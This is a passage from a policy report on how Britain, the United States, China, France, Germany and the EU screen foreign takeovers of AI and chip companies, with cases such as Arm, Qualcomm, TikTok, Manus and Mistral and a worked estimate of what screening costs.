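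Arm listed on New York's Nasdaq exchange in September 2023, valued at about $54 billion, although the British government had tried to attract it to London. SoftBank sold about a tenth of the shares and kept control. Britain kept the headquarters and much of the engineering, and customers kept a supplier that Nvidia did not own. But Arm remained under foreign control and subject to American rules. In late 2022 it decided not to sell its most advanced data-centre designs to the Chinese company Alibaba, because it expected American and British officials to refuse the export licences.

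According to CCS Insight's *SoftBank Up in Arms*, the delay caused almost 18 months of uncertainty and more than a year of underinvestment at Arm, which gave RISC-V an opening. SoftBank kept a $1.25 billion break-up fee, according to SDxCentral (2022), but gave up Nvidia shares that later multiplied in value. Nvidia's prediction about an independent Arm now looks wrong, however. Arm's revenue rose from $2.7 billion in the year to March 2022 to $4 billion three years later, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia itself have all put Arm-based processors in their data centres. Arm benefited from an AI boom whose size nobody could have counted on in 2021.

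### What business groups say screening costs

Arm could survive a failed sale because it was profitable and had a rich owner. A start-up that needs money within months is less likely to survive one. Investors also expect blocked sales to mean fewer bidders and lower prices for companies that have yet to find a buyer, and so they would be less willing to fund a company at the start.

These worries shaped the NSI Act. The bill that ministers introduced in November 2020 required buyers to notify the government of stakes of 15 percent or more in sensitive sectors. Business groups objected that this would cover many ordinary investments in young companies, and during the bill's passage ministers raised the threshold to above 25 percent.

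The complaints in the 2025 consultation were mostly about cost and breadth. TheCityUK, which represents financial and professional services, said international investors saw the system as an extra cost of doing business in Britain. It said companies notified the government of deals that might not be covered, because the penalties for a mistake were severe. It asked for an exemption for small investments in less sensitive sectors, a fast track for low-risk deals and fuller explanations of past decisions.

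TheCityUK pointed out that Britain reviewed 1,079 notifications in 2024-25. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) received 325 filings in 2024, and France and Germany received about 300 each. The comparison exaggerates the burden on foreign buyers, because British buyers take part in most of the deals notified in Britain.

Officials assumed in their cost estimates that small and medium-sized businesses would pay nothing for legal advice on the new rules. The law firm Reed Smith objected that most would need a lawyer just to find out whether the rules applied to them. Law firms earn fees from such work, but the objection is hard to dispute because even the definition of AI takes careful reading.

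The government expected its 2025 proposals to result in between 10 fewer and 35 more notifications a year, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). Its original 2020 impact assessment forecast 1,000 to 1,830 notifications a year. The 1,324 received in 2025-26 fall within that range.

Neither submission measured how much investment Britain had lost. Some investors also warn that founders will incorporate abroad, but that would not take a company outside the Act while it still had activities in the UK. Founders would have to move the work itself, which would be a much harder decision for them and a more serious loss for Britain.

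### What economists have found

The broadest evidence on start-up funding comes from *Venture Capital Investments and Merger and Acquisition Activity Around the World* (2017), in which Gordon Phillips and Alexei Zhdanov compare venture investment before and after changes in takeover law. Investment rose in countries that made takeovers easier and fell in American states that made them harder. This supports the claim that investors care about the chance to sell. But those laws affected takeovers in general, whereas British ministers prohibit very few deals, so the NSI Act probably has a smaller effect.

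Foreign owners often improve the companies they buy. In *Gifted Kids or Pushy Parents?* (2009), Jens Arnold and Beata Javorcik matched Indonesian factories bought by foreigners with similar factories that stayed domestically owned. After three years, productivity was 13.5 percentage points higher in the acquired factories. In *Innovation and Foreign Ownership* (2012), María Guadalupe, Olga Kuzmina and Catherine Thomas found that between 1990 and 2006 foreign companies tended to buy the most productive Spanish manufacturers, which then innovated more and adopted foreign technology.

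DeepMind's access to Google's money and computers fits this pattern. But factories are a poor guide to AI laboratories, because a laboratory's most valuable results may appear in another company's accounts. The studies also measure what happens inside the acquired firm, so they can't be used to value a country's loss of control over a technology it may need in a crisis.

### A worked example

The effect depends on how often ministers intervene. Suppose a start-up has a one-in-ten chance of selling itself to a foreign buyer for £400 million, and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected proceeds are £40 million. If the government blocked every foreign sale and the best domestic offer were £250 million, the expected proceeds would fall to £25 million, a cut of more than a third, which would make many investors reconsider.

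Britain rarely blocks deals. In 2025-26 ministers prohibited one, while officials reviewed 1,220 notifications. At that rate, the expected loss per notified deal is £15 million divided by 1,220, or about £12,000.

The smaller figure leaves out other costs, including delay, which alone could cost more than prohibition. A final order comes an average of 69 working days after a call-in. If investors require a return of 20 percent a year, that wait costs them about £22 million on a £400 million sale. Multiplying this by the one-in-ten chance of a sale and the 4.4 percent chance of a call-in gives an expected cost of nearly £100,000. This is a high estimate because most call-ins end without a final order and may finish sooner.

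Conditions can also lower the price, and some buyers never make an offer because they expect trouble getting approval. The average rate of prohibition is a poor guide to the risk for a sensitive company with a Chinese bidder. If the chance of a prohibition were one in twenty, the expected loss would be £750,000. Under a complete ban, the domestic offer might also fall below £250 million, because a British buyer that knew it had no foreign rivals could bid less.

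### The cost of selling early

Sales can also do harm, some of it to people who are not party to the deal. In 2025 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee described Britain as an "incubator economy", where companies start but other countries collect much of the reward. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, presented the findings in a debate the same week that an American rival bought Oxford Ionics, a quantum computing company (Parallel Parliament, *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2025). She congratulated the founders but regretted the loss of a British business, even if it kept operating in the country.

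She argued that each early sale makes the next more likely. Founders who build large companies reinvest their money and experience in new ones, as they do in the United States. A country that loses its companies early has fewer such founders. A recent survey had found that 43 percent of founders were considering leaving Britain.

Like the Lords AI committee in 2018, Stowell's committee mainly blamed a shortage of growth capital. She cited a $30 billion gap between Britain and Silicon Valley in funding rounds above $100 million. Pension funds supplied 10 percent of British venture capital, compared with more than 70 percent in the United States. A ban on foreign sales would leave the funding gap in place and remove one way companies get around it.

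DeepMind's history also complicates the argument, because a sale can produce experienced founders. David Silver, one of its best-known researchers, left to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. The British government's new AI fund chose the company as one of its first three investments.

### Alternatives to blocking

That fund, the Sovereign AI Fund, began work in April 2026 with about £500 million. It buys shares in British AI companies and offers them public computing power, research money and help winning government contracts. A minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026) that it aimed to give Britain more resilience and choice, not self-sufficiency. The fund's first three investments also included Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Alphabet created out of DeepMind, so public money can support skilled work in Britain without making the company British-owned.

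In November the fund and the British Business Bank joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, which designs AI chips in London and Bristol. The round valued the company at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Graphcore had found this kind of growth capital hard to raise. Much of the private money came from American investors, including Alphabet's CapitalG. A minority stake gives the government a share of any gain, but it does not stop a later sale unless the stake carries a veto.

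The fund is also small for its task. The October 2026 Budget confirmed another £60 million (Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*), bringing the total to about £560 million, to be shared among many companies. Google has spent far more than that on DeepMind alone.

The Budget fell short of the sovereignty plan that some had wanted. Nine days earlier, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026) had reported a warning from the government's own advisers that Britain risked becoming merely a valuable customer for AI. The trade body UKAI called the government's approach too fragmented, according to *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* (Woollacott, 2026). Most of the new money in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) was for security, including £165 million for biosecurity and £120 million for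 the AI Security Institute.

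## How the United States, China, France and the European Union decide

In 2018 the United States blocked a takeover partly because officials expected the buyer to spend less on research. That concern is closer to the regret over DeepMind's sale than any reason British ministers have given for decisions under the NSI Act. China has since undone the completed sale of an AI company. France and Germany have both added AI to their screening rules, but the deals that raised concerns about the French laboratory Mistral were too small, or of the wrong kind, to fall under those rules.

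### The United States and Qualcomm

CFIUS is a committee of government departments chaired by the Treasury. It can clear a foreign purchase, demand changes or recommend that the president prohibit it. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president the power to prohibit a purchase. The president must first find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might threaten national security, and must also find that other laws do not deal adequately with the threat. Courts cannot review those findings. CFIUS cannot review purchases by American buyers, so the suit to stop Nvidia's bid for Arm came from a competition authority.

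Broadcom, a chip company, was legally based in Singapore but did much of its business from California. It offered $117 billion for Qualcomm, an American designer of mobile phone chips that had done much to develop 5G, the latest generation of mobile networks. The board refused, so Broadcom asked Qualcomm's shareholders to replace most of the directors with its own candidates.

Qualcomm itself reported this plan to CFIUS in January 2018. Companies did not have to report such deals at the time, but CFIUS could open a review on its own initiative, according to Goodwin's *President Trump Blocks Broadcom’s Bid to Take Over Qualcomm* (2018). On 4 March the Treasury widened the review to the whole takeover, and the next day it explained its concerns in its *Letter from Treasury Department to Broadcom and Qualcomm regarding CFIUS* (2018).

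Much of the case against Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm was classified. In the public part, a letter, the Treasury argued that Qualcomm's research spending, usually second only to Intel's among chip companies, had given the United States strong influence over mobile standards. It feared that Broadcom would take a "private equity"-style approach and cut long-term research for quick profits. Broadcom had arranged $106 billion of loans for the purchase, and research spending had fallen after its earlier acquisitions. It also seemed likely to change the patent licensing business that funded Qualcomm's research. If Qualcomm fell behind, Chinese companies could gain influence over 5G, especially Huawei, which owned about 10 percent of the essential patents. The Treasury also warned that the Defense Department relied on Qualcomm's products, including some that only Qualcomm supplied, under classified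 contracts.

President Trump prohibited Broadcom's takeover of Qualcomm on 12 March. His order also disqualified Broadcom's candidates for Qualcomm's board and required Broadcom to abandon the bid permanently, according to Willkie's *The President and CFIUS Expand Exercise of CFIUS Authority* (2018). Broadcom had been moving its legal home to the United States and expected to finish by early April. The order came before the move was complete and before Qualcomm's shareholders could vote, according to Freshfields' *President Trump Blocks Broadcom Takeover of Qualcomm Despite Re-Domiciliation Efforts* (2018).

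The decision served all three aims of national capability by keeping Qualcomm's research under American control, protecting a military supplier and denying Huawei an opportunity to gain ground. But the public evidence concerned Broadcom's conduct as an owner much more than its nationality. CFIUS would not have reviewed a bid from an American company with the same debts and plans. Broadcom became an American company that April and later bought the American software companies CA Technologies and VMware. Qualcomm still cut costs after the prohibition. Also that April, it began cutting about 1,500 jobs in California under a savings plan it had promised shareholders while resisting the bid.

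British ministers could try similar reasoning under the NSI Act, but it would not have fitted DeepMind's sale, because Google was offering to spend more on research.

### Which AI companies CFIUS covers

Congress widened CFIUS's powers through the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, five months after the Qualcomm decision. Before 2018, CFIUS could review only deals that gave a foreigner control. The act extended review to some smaller investments in companies that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data (Zhou, 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). It also made filing compulsory for certain deals.

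AI is not a category of its own in the filing rules. A foreign investor in an American AI company must file in two situations:

- The company has technology that it would need an American export licence to send to the investor's country, and the investor gains control, a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in decisions about the technology.
- A foreign government owns at least 49 percent of the investor, which is buying at least 25 percent of a company with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

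Foreign investors therefore usually have to file if an AI company's software guides missiles, but may not have to if it sells ordinary office software. If Washington adds a type of AI model to its export control lists, more foreign investors in the companies that develop it will have to file. CFIUS can still review a deal that nobody had to report, even after it has closed.

After accepting a full filing, CFIUS has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation, which it can extend by 15 in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide. For simpler cases, companies can submit a short declaration and receive an answer within 30 days.

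The Trump administration has since tried to make the process easier for friendly investors. Its America First Investment Policy of February 2025 called for closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and encouraged investors from allied countries that "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries", according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). In May 2025 the Treasury began a pilot with several investors that often file with CFIUS. The plan is to vet low-risk investors in advance so that CFIUS can decide faster when they find a deal, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Advances CFIUS Known Investor Program and Requests Public Input* (2026).

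The criteria that the Treasury proposed in February 2026 consider an investor's record with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties or "Adversary Countries", according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). They do not include a list of allies, so a British fund with close Chinese partners might not qualify for the program. Since January 2025 the United States has also limited American investment in certain Chinese AI systems, which Zhou calls "reverse CFIUS".

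### China and TikTok's algorithm

China's first major intervention of this kind concerned a sale that the United States was trying to force. On 14 August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell its American business. The order relied on the same law as the Qualcomm prohibition, because ByteDance had built that business partly by buying another app, Musical.ly, in 2017.

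Two weeks later, China's commerce and science ministries revised their list of technologies that companies cannot export freely. They added "personalised information push services based on data analysis", which covers the kind of algorithm that chooses videos for each TikTok user. A company needs official approval before it enters substantive negotiations to export a restricted technology, and a licence before it exports it. ByteDance could still sell TikTok's American offices, brand and user accounts, but it needed Beijing's agreement to include the algorithm, the most valuable part of the deal. The commerce ministry presented the revision as a routine update that protected national economic security.

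The TikTok sale took more than five years. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States or face a ban on the app there. The law also barred continued cooperation with ByteDance on operating the app's algorithm. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while the United States and China negotiated.

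The TikTok deal closed in January 2026. A new American joint venture took over the app's user data, content moderation and recommendations. The American software company Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each took 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, and other investors hold the rest.

ByteDance licensed the algorithm to the joint venture rather than selling it. The venture retrains it on American users' data and runs it in Oracle's data centres. Washington gained more control over what the algorithm does in the United States, while ByteDance kept the underlying technology and could still use it elsewhere. The export rule served Beijing mainly to keep a rival from owning the technology. Some members of Congress doubted that a licence met the law's demand for complete separation from ByteDance, and outsiders cannot easily judge how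 independent the retrained system is.

### Manus and ABB's robots

China reviews foreign investments under its Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in force since 2021. An office in the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, conducts the reviews. Investors must file before they gain control of a company in an important sector, such as key technologies or internet services. Control includes the ability to materially influence a company's staffing, finance or technology, even with less than half the shares. A case can go through reviews of 15, 30 and 60 working days, according to Zhou, and the office can extend the last one.

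The office used this power against Meta on 27 April 2026. Meta had announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus, whose AI agent carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision, for more than $2 billion. Manus began in China but closed its offices there in July 2025 and moved to Singapore. According to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026), the move took the company outside American limits on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property abroad.

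The commission prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus in a one-line statement and ordered the companies to withdraw from the deal, though Manus's website already described it as part of Meta. Michigan Public's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the commission gave no reasons and that Meta said the deal had complied fully with the law. *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports only the decision.

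Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, infers that officials worried about losing technology, data and skilled staff, and saw Manus's move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid Chinese rules. He also thinks they did not want to strengthen a large American competitor. Securing China's access to AI is a less convincing motive, because Manus's software runs on Western models, so China still depends on foreign suppliers for them.

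Manus comes closer than any other case to the reversal Hogarth imagined for DeepMind. In June its early investors, including the Chinese internet company Tencent, were planning to buy it back from Meta for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By October it was independent again and had raised more than $500 million (S$639 million) in a round that included Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

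A government can reverse the sale of an AI company without destroying it, at least when other investors want to own it. Manus had much more to offer investors than DeepMind had in 2014. Its annual revenue, projected from recent sales, had risen from $100 million when Meta bought it to about $500 million in June. The effect on future founders is harder to see, but someone in Beijing who hopes to sell to an American company now has a reason to start the company abroad instead of moving it there later.

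In November 2026 the same office stopped a sale between two non-Chinese companies. SoftBank, which already owned Graphcore and controlled Arm, had agreed to buy the robotics business of the Swiss engineering group ABB for $5.375 billion. According to SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd’s Robotics Business* (2025), the purchase was conditional on approval in China, among other places. ABB named the office in a statement that Bloomberg reported and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *中国叫停软银54亿美元收购ABB机器人业务 软银AI扩张计划受挫* (2026). The unit has more than 7,000 employees and supplies robot arms to carmakers such as BMW.

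China's ban on SoftBank's purchase of ABB's robotics division applies only to the division's business in China but holds up the whole sale, according to Europa Press' *China bloquea la compra por 4.782 millones de la división de robótica* (2026). Inside IT's *China blockiert ABB-Deal mit Softbank* (2026) attributes the ban to concern that data might leave the country. The business would have passed from a Swiss company to a Japanese one, so Chinese ownership was not at stake. The reported reason suggests that the aim was denial, in this case of industrial data. The UK's NSI Act can also apply to sales between foreign companies.

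### France and Mistral

In France, the economy minister decides under the Monetary and Financial Code whether a foreign investment can go ahead. Since 2019 the sectors under review have included AI research intended for sensitive uses, such as defence or essential public services. A buyer from outside the European Union needs approval to take control of such a company or to hold more than 25 percent of its votes, or 10 percent if the company is listed on a stock exchange. A buyer from inside the Union needs approval only to take control.

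In December 2020 the French minister used this law to turn down a bid by the American company Teledyne for Photonis, which makes night-vision equipment for armed forces. The aim was to secure a military supply. HLD, a Paris investment group, bought Photonis the next year for €370 million, well below Teledyne's offer.

Mistral's main deals needed no such approval. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the company in Paris in 2023, and French politicians soon treated it as Europe's best hope of competing with OpenAI. In February 2024 it announced a partnership in which Microsoft would sell Mistral's models through its Azure cloud service, provide computing power for training and invest €15 million, which would convert into shares at the next funding round. Mistral was worth about €2 billion, so Microsoft would own less than 1 percent.

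The investment gave Microsoft little influence, but the cloud contract could have given it more. A company that trains its models in a supplier's data centres may have to stop work if the supplier withdraws or raises its price. If most customers also buy the models through that supplier's online store, the supplier can take a larger share of the revenue or promote a competitor. An American government order to Microsoft could also cut off the company's access, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic did to users in Britain. Investment screening is based on who owns shares and votes, which a computing contract does not transfer.

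Critics in the European Parliament objected to Mistral's partnership with Microsoft because of Mistral's earlier lobbying. Mistral had pushed for lighter rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, arguing that strict ones would hurt European companies trying to catch up with American ones. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, said the partnership made that argument look like a front for large American technology companies. Mistral replied that it remained independent, and it also offered its models through Amazon and Google. Britain's CMA decided in May 2024 that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation.

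Mistral has since tried to reduce its reliance on American clouds. In June 2025 it announced its own computing service in France, which would still use 18,000 Nvidia chips. European ownership of the data centre protects Mistral from a decision by Microsoft, but not from American limits on chip exports.

ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025, as part of a €1.7 billion round that valued the French firm at €11.7 billion. ASML became the largest shareholder, with about 11 percent, and took a seat on the committee that advises Mistral on strategy. The founders kept large stakes, and the other shareholders included the French state investment bank Bpifrance, Nvidia and American funds such as Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed.

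ASML's stake is too small for it to run Mistral, but Mistral may find it hard to raise money or agree to a sale if ASML objects. France had no power to review the stake, because ASML is an EU company and did not take control. Few French politicians would have wanted to review it. The investment came from a European company and was on a scale that Graphcore could not raise in Britain. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had said in January 2025 that the company was not for sale and planned to list on a stock exchange. If an American company tried to buy control, the minister could review the purchase to the extent that Mistral's work had sensitive uses, and Mistral has contracts with the French armed forces.

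### Germany, Kuka and the EU regulation

Germany tightened its rules after allowing the sale of Kuka, a Bavarian company whose robot arms build cars. In 2016 Midea, a Chinese maker of household appliances, offered about €4.5 billion for Kuka. Sigmar Gabriel, the economy minister, looked for a European company to make a rival offer, but none did. The law let him examine non-EU buyers' purchases of stakes of 25 percent or more, but he could block them only if they endangered public order or security. His ministry found no such danger and did not open a formal review.

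Midea promised to protect Kuka's jobs and its Augsburg headquarters until the end of 2023, but it did not promise to keep the management. Till Reuter, the chief executive who had supported the sale, left in December 2018. Midea bought out the last small shareholders in 2022.

Germany then lowered its thresholds and lengthened its list of sensitive businesses. Since May 2021, a buyer from outside the EU has had to notify the economy ministry before taking 20 percent or more of the votes in certain AI companies. These companies develop AI that improves its own algorithms and could be used for purposes such as cyber attacks, impersonating people to spread disinformation, or surveillance for internal repression. As in Britain's 2021 regulations, the system's potential uses matter more than how advanced it is. The ministry needs the federal cabinet's approval to prohibit a purchase.

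These rules might not require notification of Kuka's sale today. The robotics category covers machines for unusual conditions, such as handling explosives or working deep under water, rather than ordinary factory robots. The ministry could still review the deal on its own initiative, and the legal test is now easier to meet. Under that test, a purchase must be likely to impair public order or security in Germany or another EU country. Both the AI list and this test serve mainly to keep technology from rivals, and neither allows Germany to protect a headquarters for its own sake.

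The EU added a common framework in 2019. Its screening regulation lets governments consider the effect of a purchase on critical technologies, including AI, and requires them to share information about the deals they review. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can give an opinion, but it cannot approve or block a deal.

In December 2025, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on a stricter version of the 2019 regulation. Every member state will have to screen investments in a minimum list of sectors that includes AI, quantum technology and semiconductors. The new rules will also cover purchases by foreign companies through EU subsidiaries. They apply 18 months after they enter into force, so the 2019 regulation still governs deals in December 2026. The country where the target company is based will still make the final decision, so a French minister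 could approve the sale of a French company even if Germany or the Commission objected.

### Allies or rivals

France has the clearest record of refusing a buyer from an allied country, but it refused the American company Teledyne to protect a military supplier. It has not blocked an American purchase of a leading AI laboratory. French law gives investors from elsewhere in the EU much more freedom than it gives Americans or Britons.

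The United States has also restricted buyers from allied countries. President Biden prohibited Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel in January 2025. President Trump allowed the purchase that June, after Nippon Steel gave the government a special share that lets it veto moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or jobs abroad. That condition protects domestic decision-making and jobs more directly than any that British ministers have imposed under the NSI Act. Still, the planned fast track and the limits on investment in China show that current American policy is aimed mainly at rivals.

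Most of the takeovers Germany has prohibited involved Chinese buyers, although a Taiwanese company's bid for the wafer maker Siltronic lapsed in 2022 because the ministry did not finish its review in time. The EU regulation applies to buyers from any country outside the Union, so a British or American buyer faces the same procedure as a Chinese one, even if the result is usually different.

China stopped an American buyer in the Manus case and a Japanese one in the ABB case. It regards both countries as competitors, so neither case shows how it would treat a buyer from a friendlier state.
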